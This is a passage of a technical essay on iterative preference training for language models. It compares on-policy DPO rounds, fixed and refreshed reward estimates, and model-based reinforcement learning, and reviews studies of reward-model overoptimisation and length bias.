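- **Offline learning:** at least κ/ε², where κ is the coverage at the start.
- **On-policy rounds:** the larger of R²/ε² and κ ln(R/ε).

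With κ = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline learning needs about 1,000,000 pairs and on-policy rounds need about 40,000. An ε of 0.1 means the odds between any two responses are within about 22 per cent of their target values. The offline figure is for a worst case, in which the starting policy rarely gives the responses that matter, and it applies to every method that learns only from the starting policy's pairs, including those that fit a separate reward model.

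These figures leave out large constants. In the on-policy bound, the constants run into the thousands even when β is about 1/R, as the comparison assumes, and they grow at least with the square of the number of features. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage for on-policy sampling only when the required error is small. Both approaches also need roughly κ pairs before they learn anything reliable, so on-policy rounds can still fail if the first batch misses the good responses.

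The analysis suggests how to divide the data among batches. Early batches should be large because coverage is poor, and the last should be large because only more data can reduce the remaining noise. The batches in between can be smaller. Kim and colleagues prove that if coverage improves fast enough, the number of rounds no longer depends on ε, and the total amount of data is close to the size of the first and last batches combined.

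They also show that careful selection can replace good initial coverage. If half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution designed to vary along all the features, two rounds are enough and κ disappears from the bound. But computing that distribution requires the features of all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model.

### What the rounds converge to when the estimate is fixed

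The theorem assumes that the labels reflect the true reward. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels come from a flawed source, the policy converges to that source's preferences instead. With a fixed reward estimate r̂ and the original reference, the policy therefore approaches the optimum for r̂ over successive rounds. Better coverage reduces the number of samples this takes, but it doesn't bring that optimum closer to what people want.

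Scores have an advantage over labels because they give the exact gap between two responses, without the randomness of a single comparison. Kim and colleagues point out that, in the linear setting, enough varied pairs would determine θ exactly. Further rounds would then be unnecessary. The linear theorem therefore explains why rounds help with noisy labels better than it explains why they help with a fixed reward estimate.

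For score gaps, they prove a separate theorem that covers more general models. It applies to reward distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce score gaps, as REBEL does. After K rounds, the error is at most the largest of three terms:

- a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for labels;
- a term that shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds;
- an error floor that depends only on the reward estimate.

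The floor is the average absolute error of r̂ on the target policy's responses, after subtracting the mean error for each prompt and dividing by β. More samples and more rounds reduce the first two terms but not the floor.

In the running example, suppose the estimate gives C a score of 3 when its true reward is 2, and scores A and B correctly. With β = 1, the floor is 0.012, because the target rarely produces C. With β = 0.2, the floor is 2.4, almost 200 times as high, because the target now produces C more than half the time and dividing by a smaller β magnifies the error. As the rounds bring the final policy closer to the target, the policy reproduces this error more closely.

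### Comparisons from 2024

Several experiments in 2024 had already found that sampling from the current policy helps. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had a large language model label pairs of responses sampled from the current policy at every training step. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to those from offline DPO in 64 per cent of cases, preferred the offline summaries in 8 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Offline DPO got worse after about 3,500 training steps, while the online version kept improving. But the offline runs learned from human labels and the online runs from AI labels, so the difference in labels may account for some of the gain.

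In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when sampling new responses matters. They fitted reward models to preferences based on length, then varied how many times they updated the policy between batches of new responses. More frequent sampling worked better when the reward was highest for very short responses, which the reference policy rarely gave, but made little difference when the reward was highest for responses of average length. This fits the coverage explanation, since new samples add little if the reference policy already gives high-reward responses.

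*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports results that are harder to reconcile with it. The study treated an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and used it to label four public datasets. Online and offline training both used the IPO loss and started from the same labels, but the online runs used a second preference model, trained on those labels and then frozen, to rank new responses. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally did better, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets.

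Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Only the order of the responses and rankings had changed, yet on most datasets the new policy did little better than one from ordinary offline training. The exception was a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where shuffling reduced performance much less.

Another experiment trained the starting policy offline on pairs written by the final online policies and labelled by the model that served as the true judge. This improved the policy only slightly, even though, by the density ratio, these pairs should cover a good policy very well. Data close to the starting policy's own responses did help.

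In Kim and colleagues' analysis, every fit finds the exact optimum for its batch, so the order of the pairs makes no difference, but real training changes the policy in small steps from its current behaviour. With the shuffled data, the policy trained on some pairs from late in the online run before it was likely to write such responses, and on others after it was no longer likely to. Coverage of the target therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The data also seem to need to match what the policy produces at each stage of training, which on-policy rounds ensure automatically. However, Tang and colleagues used policies with 770 million parameters, and larger models may depend less on the order.

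### New rounds against repeated passes

Kim and colleagues' experiments avoid the change of judge in Guo and colleagues' comparison. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts over five rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two summaries of every post, and a frozen 6.9-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. The comparison policy was trained for five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both policies therefore started with the same data, and the same reward model ranked all their training pairs.

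The on-policy runs did clearly better, both on the reward model's scores and when GPT-5 mini compared their summaries with the starting model's. The policy that reused its first pairs soon stopped improving and declined after the first pass. The results are averaged over five runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

DPO was run in the chat set-up from the REBEL test, but with the original reference policy throughout. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0 per cent to 39.8 after one round, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs gave 41.3 per cent. The difference was larger with soft labels, where three rounds gave 44.0 per cent and three passes gave 36.5.

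Training in rounds did less well on academic tests. DPO scored 57.2 per cent on the truthfulness test after three offline passes and 55.5 per cent after three rounds, and offline DPO was also slightly ahead on a set of science questions. The chat experiment had no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

These results support the prediction that new responses are better than old ones. They do not test the theorem's rate of convergence, because Kim and colleagues did not measure coverage or the distance to the target. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3, but many kinds of training level off in this way.

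### How often to sample again

If new responses help because they match the current policy, they should become less useful as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues found that training tolerates some delay. Performance held steady when they shuffled the online data slightly, and fell sharply only when they shuffled it more.

Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar tolerance on maths, where waiting 100 updates before replacing the copy that writes responses did no harm, but not on user requests. The same number of updates meant very different things in the two tasks:

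| | Maths | User requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts available for training | more than 250,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts in each update | 64 | 32 |
| Prompts used in 100 updates | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| Share of the training prompts | less than 3% | 320% |
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 |

On user requests, the policy trained on all the prompts more than three times in 100 updates. The smaller β also let it move farther from its reference policy. How far the policy has moved since it generated the responses is therefore a better measure of how outdated they are than the number of updates.

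At shorter intervals, the results on user requests depended partly on the judge. With GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard, training at an interval of 10 updates scored well below fully online training. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, intervals of 10, 5 and 1 scored 59.4, 60.7 and 60.1. The advantage of DPO with new responses over offline DPO is more robust. On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, the runs with new responses had length-controlled win rates between 58.5 and 62.8 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for offline DPO.

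The maths results test sampling less directly, because the DPO runs with new responses also updated the reference policy, while the offline run kept it fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it because online DPO with a fixed reference tended to collapse into very short solutions. At the start of training, shorter solutions were more often correct, and an unstable run could shorten solutions too much. But GRPO did about as well with a fixed reference, so updating the reference was not essential to the gain. On user requests, all the methods kept the original reference, so the reference cannot explain the gap there.

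Sampling new responses also had side effects. On user requests, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length, so Lanchantin and colleagues selected the final models by a length-adjusted score. On maths, the entropy of the policy's next-token predictions fell sharply in every run with new responses, and a bonus for higher entropy did not reliably prevent this. A policy with lower entropy may cover its own likely solutions very well but produce fewer unusual ones.

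Sampling from the current policy produces new responses, but the prompts stay the same. After online DPO on user requests alone, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both user requests and maths problems with an answer checker, accuracy reached 57.3 per cent. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 65.6 per cent, slightly above the 62.8 per cent from user requests alone.

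## How this differs from iterative model-based reinforcement learning

In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, the responses kept changing while the scorer stayed fixed. Researchers who use model-based reinforcement learning in robotics and control also train policies against learned models, but they usually refit the model as the policy changes. Their argument for refitting is clear, and most of it also applies to language models.

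### Planning in a learned model

A reinforcement learning task has states, actions, transitions and rewards. In a maze, the state is the current square, an action is a move, and the transition determines which square the move leads to. The reward might be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Model-free methods learn only by trying actions in the real environment. Model-based methods also learn to predict transitions, and often rewards, and use the predictions to improve the policy. They work in a cycle:

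1. Act in the real environment and record the results.
2. Fit the model to the records so far.
3. Plan, which means finding a policy that does well according to the model.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Dyna mixes planning with real experience. Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tests it on a maze of 6 by 9 squares. For each real move, the program made k hypothetical moves inside its learned model. It learned from both kinds in the same way, but only real moves updated the model. With k = 100, the program generally followed the shortest route by its fourth trip to the goal, while it learned much more slowly with k = 0.

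Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used neural networks to apply the idea to simulated robots. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), repeatedly refits a model to real data. It then uses the model to predict a few steps ahead from states in that data, and trains the policy on those predictions. On the Ant task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method after 3 million.

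### In chat, the unknown part is the reward

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. As Swamy and colleagues note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, these transitions are deterministic and known, so they don't need to be learned. But the developer doesn't know how people will judge the finished response, so the learned model is the reward estimate.

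A preference label corresponds to a real move in Dyna, and a reward model's score to a hypothetical one. Swamy and colleagues point out that with a reward model, one could in theory compute the best policy without sampling from it. Sampling is a practical way to do that computation. For this reason, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO and DPO as planning algorithms when they optimise against a fixed reward.

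RLHF with a refreshed reward estimate is thus a form of iterative model-based learning, while DPO rounds with a fixed estimate and PPO against a frozen reward model both plan repeatedly in one learned model. The word "online" can obscure this difference. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines an algorithm as online if it can query new preferences during training. By that definition, rounds with a fixed estimate are offline even though all their responses are on-policy.

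### Two early systems with a refreshed estimate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) updated the reward estimate continuously. While an agent acted in an Atari game or a robot simulator and trained on predicted rewards, people compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The agent acted in the real game or simulator, so the reward was the only part of the environment that was learned, as in RLHF for chat models.

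Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. For the robotics tasks, they trained agents with 700 human comparisons. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the total was less than an hour. They report that collecting feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the reward estimate in batches. Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of very good responses in the data. They therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policy, mixed the new labels with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this process, about once a week according to Xiong and colleagues.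 RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

### The procedures side by side

| | Iterative model-based RL | RLHF with a refreshed estimate | DPO rounds with a fixed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Transitions, often also rewards | Reward | Reward |
| Data behind it | Real steps taken by successive policies | Labels on responses from successive policies | Labels that existed before the first round |
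| Refitting | After each batch of real steps | After each batch of labels | Never |
| Policy optimisation | Planning or reinforcement learning on predicted steps | Usually PPO, sometimes DPO | DPO on ranked responses |
| New labels in each cycle | None, because the environment supplies the outcomes | One batch, from people or a stand-in | None |
| Where errors appear | In states with little data, growing over long predictions | In kinds of response that are newer than the latest labels | In responses unlike those labelled at the start |
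| What happens to them | New steps expose errors that the policy runs into | New labels expose errors in responses that the policy gives | They remain, and training favours overrated responses |

### Ross and Bagnell's argument for refitting

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first analysed a method that never refits. It collects one batch of data from a chosen exploration distribution, fits a model and plans a policy π̂. They prove that π̂ falls short of any other policy π′ by at most

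planning error + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] × H × model error.

The model error is an average over the exploration data, and H converts it into an error in total cost. The factor c(π) is the largest ratio between how often π reaches a situation and how often the data contain it, so it is a density ratio like κ in the previous section.

No method can avoid c(π′), since a learner can't expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. The weakness of using a single batch is the factor c(π̂), because π̂ is unknown when the data are chosen and planning steers it towards situations whose value the model overestimates. Ross and Bagnell show that π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than the policy that collected the data.

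Xiong and colleagues derive a counterpart for language models. If r is the true reward, r̂ the estimate and π̂ the best policy for r̂, then for any other policy π

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − β KL(π ‖ π̂).

The first term measures how far the estimate falls below the true reward on π's responses, and the second measures how far it exceeds the true reward on the learned policy's responses. In the running example with β = 0.2, if C's true reward is 0 instead of the estimated 2, the average error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.002, because C is so rare. But the learned policy gives C 59 per cent of the time, so the average error on its responses is 1.17. The learned policy's true J is −0.45, compared with 0.10 for the untrained reference and 0.55 for the best policy.

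The problem comes from the learned policy's density ratio relative to the reference policy, which is 586, compared with 9.5 for the best policy.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to refit repeatedly. In each iteration, half of the new data come from the exploration distribution and half from the current policy, and the model trains on everything so far. The bound becomes

planning error + c(π′) × H × (best achievable model error + a term that shrinks with more refits),

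and c(π̂) is gone. In the example, so few pairs from the reference policy include C that its score may rest on a couple of noisy labels. Among 1,000 pairs from the learned policy, about 485 compare C with another response. The overrated response becomes common, and the next labels correct it.

The experiments used a simulated helicopter that had to learn to hover and to perform an aerobatic manoeuvre. Iterative refitting worked with all three exploration distributions tested. In the hovering tests, the single-batch method did well with only one of the three.

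### How well the premises fit language models

The guarantee requires exploration data that resemble the responses a good policy would give. Refitting on the policy's own responses corrects overrated responses much better than underrated ones. Suppose C's true reward is 2 but its estimated reward is 0. With β = 0.2, the trained policy would produce C only about once in 16,000 responses, so hardly any new labels would involve it.

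Sutton found the same problem in a maze where a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. All three versions of Dyna kept updating their models, but only one found the shortcut, because it had a bonus for trying actions it had not tried recently. Ross and Bagnell's exploration data can help with this problem if the data include the missing behaviour. In their helicopter tests, an earlier method that used an expert's flights only in the first iteration stopped improving too soon. They therefore keep exploration data at half of the total. In RLHF, by contrast, the share of old labels shrinks with every new batch unless the developer prevents it.

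Another premise is that some model in the class fits all the data well. This is hard to check for human preferences, which can be cyclic and change over time. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on all their labels, agreed with 74 per cent of held-out labels for the early models' responses but only 67 per cent for the newest policies' responses. The newer responses were better and harder to tell apart, so the drop does not prove that the reward model was too limited.

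In general, the shrinking term falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of refits, so 100 refits reduce it to a tenth and four only to a half. The helicopter runs used 50 or 100 iterations, which would be a lot of labelling campaigns. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or a random mixture of all of them, but not necessarily the last. Finding the best policy takes further human judgements.

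The planning error deserves more attention in RLHF than it gets in control problems with good solvers. Real DPO rounds are inexact, so repeating them with the same reward estimate can reduce this error, while refitting the estimate reduces the other terms of the bound. A developer can therefore run several rounds between refits, but more rounds are only worthwhile while the planning error is larger than the rest of the bound.

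RLHF also has a safeguard, the KL penalty, that Ross and Bagnell's analysis lacks. With β = 1, the learned policy in the example gives C less than one per cent of the time, and the average error on its responses is 0.013 instead of 1.17. A strong penalty can partly replace refitting, but it also limits improvement. Xiong and colleagues analyse lowering each score by an allowance for its uncertainty, which also needs no new labels.

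### Objective mismatch

A refitted model can predict held-out data well, which is how developers normally judge it, and still lead to poor control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They took a model for balancing a pole on a cart and altered only its last layer, searching for changes that reduced the controller's reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood on held-out data improved slightly.

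In model-based reinforcement learning, objective mismatch is the problem that developers train the model for accuracy but use it to obtain reward. Planning makes the problem worse because, as *Mismatched No More* (2021) points out, an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, found that most methods still train the model for accurate prediction.

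Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, extend the idea to RLHF, where reward models often agree with only 60 to 75 per cent of held-out comparisons. A reward model that predicts those comparisons better need not produce a better policy. The running example shows why. Let the true rewards be 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and compare two imperfect estimates on pairs from the reference policy:

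| Estimate | Scores of A, B, C | Extra prediction loss on held-out pairs | True J of the resulting policy (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Overrates C | 0, 1, 2 | 0.0009 | −0.45 |
| Underrates B | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.0047 | 0.44 |

The estimate that overrates C has only about a fifth of the other estimate's extra loss, because C hardly ever appears in the held-out pairs. A developer who chose by held-out loss would pick the estimate that overrates C and get a policy worse than the reference. Held-out pairs sampled from the trained policy would expose the mistake, but they would need new labels.

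Experiments do not always show a mismatch. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward estimate by having each pick the best of N summaries. As N grew, the estimates that predicted held-out preferences better also picked better summaries. But picking the best of N can raise a response's probability at most N-fold, and N was at most 25. Training with a small β can change a policy much more, as the ratio of 586 shows, so prediction accuracy may be a worse guide for such training.

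RLHF adds a third component that can be mismatched with the others. Lambert and Calandra list the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation, and note that success on one does not guarantee success on the next. They argue that DPO links the reward model and the policy but does not solve the problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result. When DPO runs in rounds using a separate model's scores, the reward model and the policy are separate again, so the mismatch between them can return.

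### Where the analogy fails

In control, model errors compound because the model predicts each later step from its own previous prediction. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) traces part of objective mismatch to this compounding, because developers train models on single steps but plan over many. Ross and Bagnell's H grows with the square of the planning horizon, and at about 100 steps it is 9,900 times the range of possible costs per step. Janner and colleagues found that 500-step predictions were too inaccurate for learning on their Hopper task, while single-step predictions kept much of the benefit.

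Single-turn chat has no such chain, because the reward model scores real, finished text. Xiong and colleagues' formula therefore has no factor like H. Errors in the reward estimate still matter because training selects for them, but developers don't need MBPO's remedy of planning only a few steps ahead.

The cost of preference labels in RLHF is a good reason to get as much as possible out of each reward estimate before replacing it. In model-based reinforcement learning, a robot or a game supplies the outcome of every action automatically, so refitting the model needs no human judgement. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MBPO often trains on 5 to 20 times as many predicted steps as real ones, but it still needs the real steps to limit the model's errors. In RLHF, the real data are preference labels, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated relabelling effective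 but expensive and slow.

In control tasks, the environment also often supplies the true reward, so a developer can run a new policy and see whether it has improved. In chat, even this check requires new judgements of the policy's responses.

The analogy becomes closer again when a language model acts over many turns, because the next state then depends on things the developer doesn't know in advance, such as a user's reply, a program's output or the movement of a physical object. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early system of this kind with a refreshed reward model, in which people asked agents to build towers. The researchers collected feedback on 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model and an agent, then repeated the cycle with feedback on the new agent.

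Sampling in such settings is harder than in chat, where it takes only computing time. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a robot arm by having a user select the preferred runs from each new batch. After three batches of 50 runs, the robot lifted an object to 19.8 cm on its way to the target, up from 10.7 cm. In a simulated comparison using the same number of preference labels, a method that fits a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning needed about twice as much interaction with the environment as theirs, because optimising the policy against the learned reward took further runs.

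A developer can avoid the extra runs by training against a simulated user or a learned model of the environment. The transitions, like the rewards, are then predictions, so errors can compound over turns as they do in control tasks. The developer may also need to refit both the simulator and the reward estimate when the policy changes.

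## Errors in the reward estimate, fixed and refreshed

An error in a fixed reward estimate can do little harm for several rounds and then ruin the policy. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C in the running example are 0, 1 and −1. The fixed estimate of 0, 1 and 2 is then correct for A and B but far too high for the rare response C.

### Overoptimisation in the running example

With β = 1 and a reference that moves to the latest policy after every round, exact rounds give these averages:

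| Rounds | Probability of C | KL from the original policy | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 2.67 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.586 | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

The estimated and true rewards both rise for three rounds, because the policy mostly shifts probability from A to B and the estimate is right about those two. After that, probability shifts from B to C. The estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, and by round 5 the policy is worse than it was before training. A developer who tracked only the estimated reward would see steady progress and miss this overoptimisation.

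Keeping the original reference prevents this only if β is large enough. With β = 1, exact rounds stay at a true reward of 0.22, which is safe but misses the gains of rounds 2 and 3. With β = 0.2, the true reward is already −0.19 after the first exact round.

A single label on C would probably have been enough to avoid the collapse. If C was so rare that none of the labelled pairs included it, its score of 2 is an extrapolation, perhaps from a feature such as length that increases from A to B to C. One comparison of B with C would then be the only direct evidence about C, and B would win it 88 per cent of the time. If B wins and each response has its own free score, that result pushes C's score down without limit, and later rounds settle on B, with a true reward close to 1. A neural network would change less after one label, and there is a 12 per cent chance that the label wrongly favours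 C. The majority of five comparisons would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

After the third round, just before the true reward starts to fall, about one in five pairs of the policy's responses includes C, so about 20 of 100 new labels would be on pairs with C. With a fixed estimate, people don't label those pairs, and the estimate ranks C first in all of them.

### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

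Measuring a curve like this with human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to its preferences, optimised GPT-3 policies against them, and treated the large model's score as the true reward. It rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the results of reinforcement learning fitted the formula

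R(d) = d (a − b log d),

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 labels the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping: it did not improve the true reward that the policy reached at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict what refreshing the estimate would gain. Divide the distance d into k equal stretches and refit the reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

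k R(d/k) = d (a − b log d + b log k),

so refreshing adds b d log k. Taken literally, the formula also makes the highest achievable reward k times as large, which cannot continue for long, and they expected it to fail beyond some value of k.

Refreshing the estimate would also leave some errors in place. If an estimate equals the true reward plus independent noise, optimisation selects partly for the noise. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of error makes progress slower than it looks, but it cannot make the true reward fall. Errors like the one about C, on responses unlike the labelled ones, cause the fall.

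DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct methods and seven values of β. As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula fitted the curves well. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs was a poor predictor of policy quality.

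Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to a weakness that Song and colleagues also identified. The DPO loss can stay equally low while probability moves to responses that nobody labelled. Scoring new responses in each round helps only if the scores are right.

More recent work asks how much improvement a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If a developer chooses M pairs in advance, the labels carry information about at most 2M responses, of which some fraction p suits any given prompt. At best, the policy picks the best of those 2pM, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by at most about s√(2 log n). A limit of D on the KL divergence has a similar effect, so the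 average gain is at most

s √(2 min(D, log(1 + 2pM))).

More rounds on the same labels cannot raise this ceiling. New labels raise it slowly, and going from 1,000 labels to a million increases it by only about 40 per cent.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and fitted Qwen3 models to between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) fitted the growth in the highest true reward with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but √M and M did much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

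Real rewards are not independent in this way, since a label on one response usually also helps a reward model estimate the rewards of similar ones. The theorem also requires the developer to choose the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, so it does not cover a refreshed estimate, where a policy trained on earlier labels writes the next responses to be judged.

### Four rounds with a refreshed estimate

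In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the effects of refreshing the reward estimate. They used a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and used PPO to train a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They measured estimated and true reward on 2,000 unseen instructions, using eight random seeds for all but one configuration, which had four.

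The first round is an ordinary run against a fixed reward estimate. The true reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. That is a large divergence. In a response of the maximum length, 256 tokens, it would make each token about twice as probable, on average, as it was at the start.

For the later rounds, Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of making three choices:

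| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | All so far, only the newest, or a sample from all rounds | All so far was best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward to optimise | The newest model, the average or lowest score of all models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the average and lowest scores improved considerably with larger ones |
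| Starting policy | The initial policy, the latest one, or a blend of earlier and later weights | The initial policy was safest |

When training restarted from the initial policy, all three ways of choosing labels kept the true reward positive at distances where it had collapsed in the first round. The version that used only the newest labels trained its reward model on 1,000 labels, as many as in the first round, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. Which responses the labels covered also mattered. Using all the labels helped further, but each new reward model took more compute to train than the last.

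The gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Some of the remaining error was not visible in the averages. At high KL divergences, the distributions of estimated and true rewards moved apart again in every round. The log k in the 2022 formula also predicts shrinking gains, since log k increases by 0.69 from the first round to the second, 0.41 from the second to the third and 0.29 from the third to the fourth.

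But that formula describes training that starts each round from the latest policy, which worked worst in these experiments. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average but could not recover the runs that had overoptimised severely.

Starting from the latest policy also moved the reference for the KL penalty, but this can hardly explain the failure, because with β at 0.0001 a divergence of 200 lowers the objective by only 0.02. Wolf and colleagues point instead to the loss of variety after prolonged training. The running example shows why this makes recovery difficult. After ten rounds the policy gives C about 222 times as often as B. With a corrected estimate of 0, 1 and −1, B would be ahead again in the third exact round. But a set of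 16 samples would include B only 7 per cent of the time, and if all 16 responses are C, their scores are equal and DPO has no pair to learn from.

### How much of this applies to DPO

The experiment used PPO, small models and a simulated labeller. The labeller was a reward model with fixed, consistent preferences, so refreshing may be harder with labels from people. On the other hand, the first-round collapse probably exaggerates the danger of freezing a good reward model, because the one in that round had only 1,000 training labels. Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning with fewer than 2,000, and published reward models often learn from hundreds of thousands.

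Iterative DPO also tends to stay closer to the starting policy. In the REBEL experiments on Reddit summaries, it ended at a KL divergence of about 28. But the point of collapse depends on the task, response length and reward model, so 200 is not a safe limit for other set-ups. When DPO always treats the higher-scoring response as the winner, a slight overestimate of C that puts it ahead of B does as much harm as a large one.

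No published study seems to compare fixed and refreshed estimates in rounds of DPO with the same total number of labels. The nearest studies collect new labels in every round and examine how best to use them. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) examines whether to use more of a labelling budget in the earlier or the later of three rounds. *PILAF* (2025) compares ways of sampling the responses for labelling, and starts all its second-round runs from the same policy.

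Wolf and colleagues' study leaves the same gap for PPO. Their refreshed runs had used up to 4,000 labels by the last round, but they did no run with a fixed estimate fitted to 4,000 labels on the initial policy's responses. That comparison is needed because more labels reduce overoptimisation even if they are all collected before training starts. For DPO, a fair test would give one group of runs all 4,000 labels before the first round and the other group 1,000 in each of four rounds, with the same prompts and number of updates.

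### Stopping in time

New labels are expensive, so many remedies for overoptimisation keep the estimate fixed. The simplest is to stop optimising before the true reward falls. In the running example, it is best to stop after round 3, but the scores don't show this.

Finding the peak takes some human judgements, though far fewer than training a reward model. People would prefer a response from round 5 to one from round 3 in only 37 per cent of comparisons. About 110 comparisons would be enough to detect a difference of this size four times out of five. The developer could then keep the earlier policy, or add the new labels to the old ones and refit the reward estimate.

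### Penalising length

A developer who already knows what the reward estimate overrates can correct for it directly. The best-known case is length. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, updating the reference model each time. The first round used existing responses from a preference dataset, and a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model ranked the responses in the second and third. Without a correction for length, the average response on AlpacaEval 2 grew from about 1,400 characters to 5,600, much of it repetition.

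Their method, iLR-DPO, adds a length term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(g + α (|y_w| − |y_l|)).

Here g is the implicit-reward gap between winner and loser, |y| is the number of tokens, and α is 0.02. A winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser starts with an advantage of 2, so its first update is proportional to σ(−2), or 0.12, instead of 0.5. For a winner that is 100 tokens shorter, it is proportional to 0.88, so the policy at first learns about seven times as much from the shorter winner. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the loss would be lowest where g equals the score gap minus α times the length difference, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.02 per token from every score.

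| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
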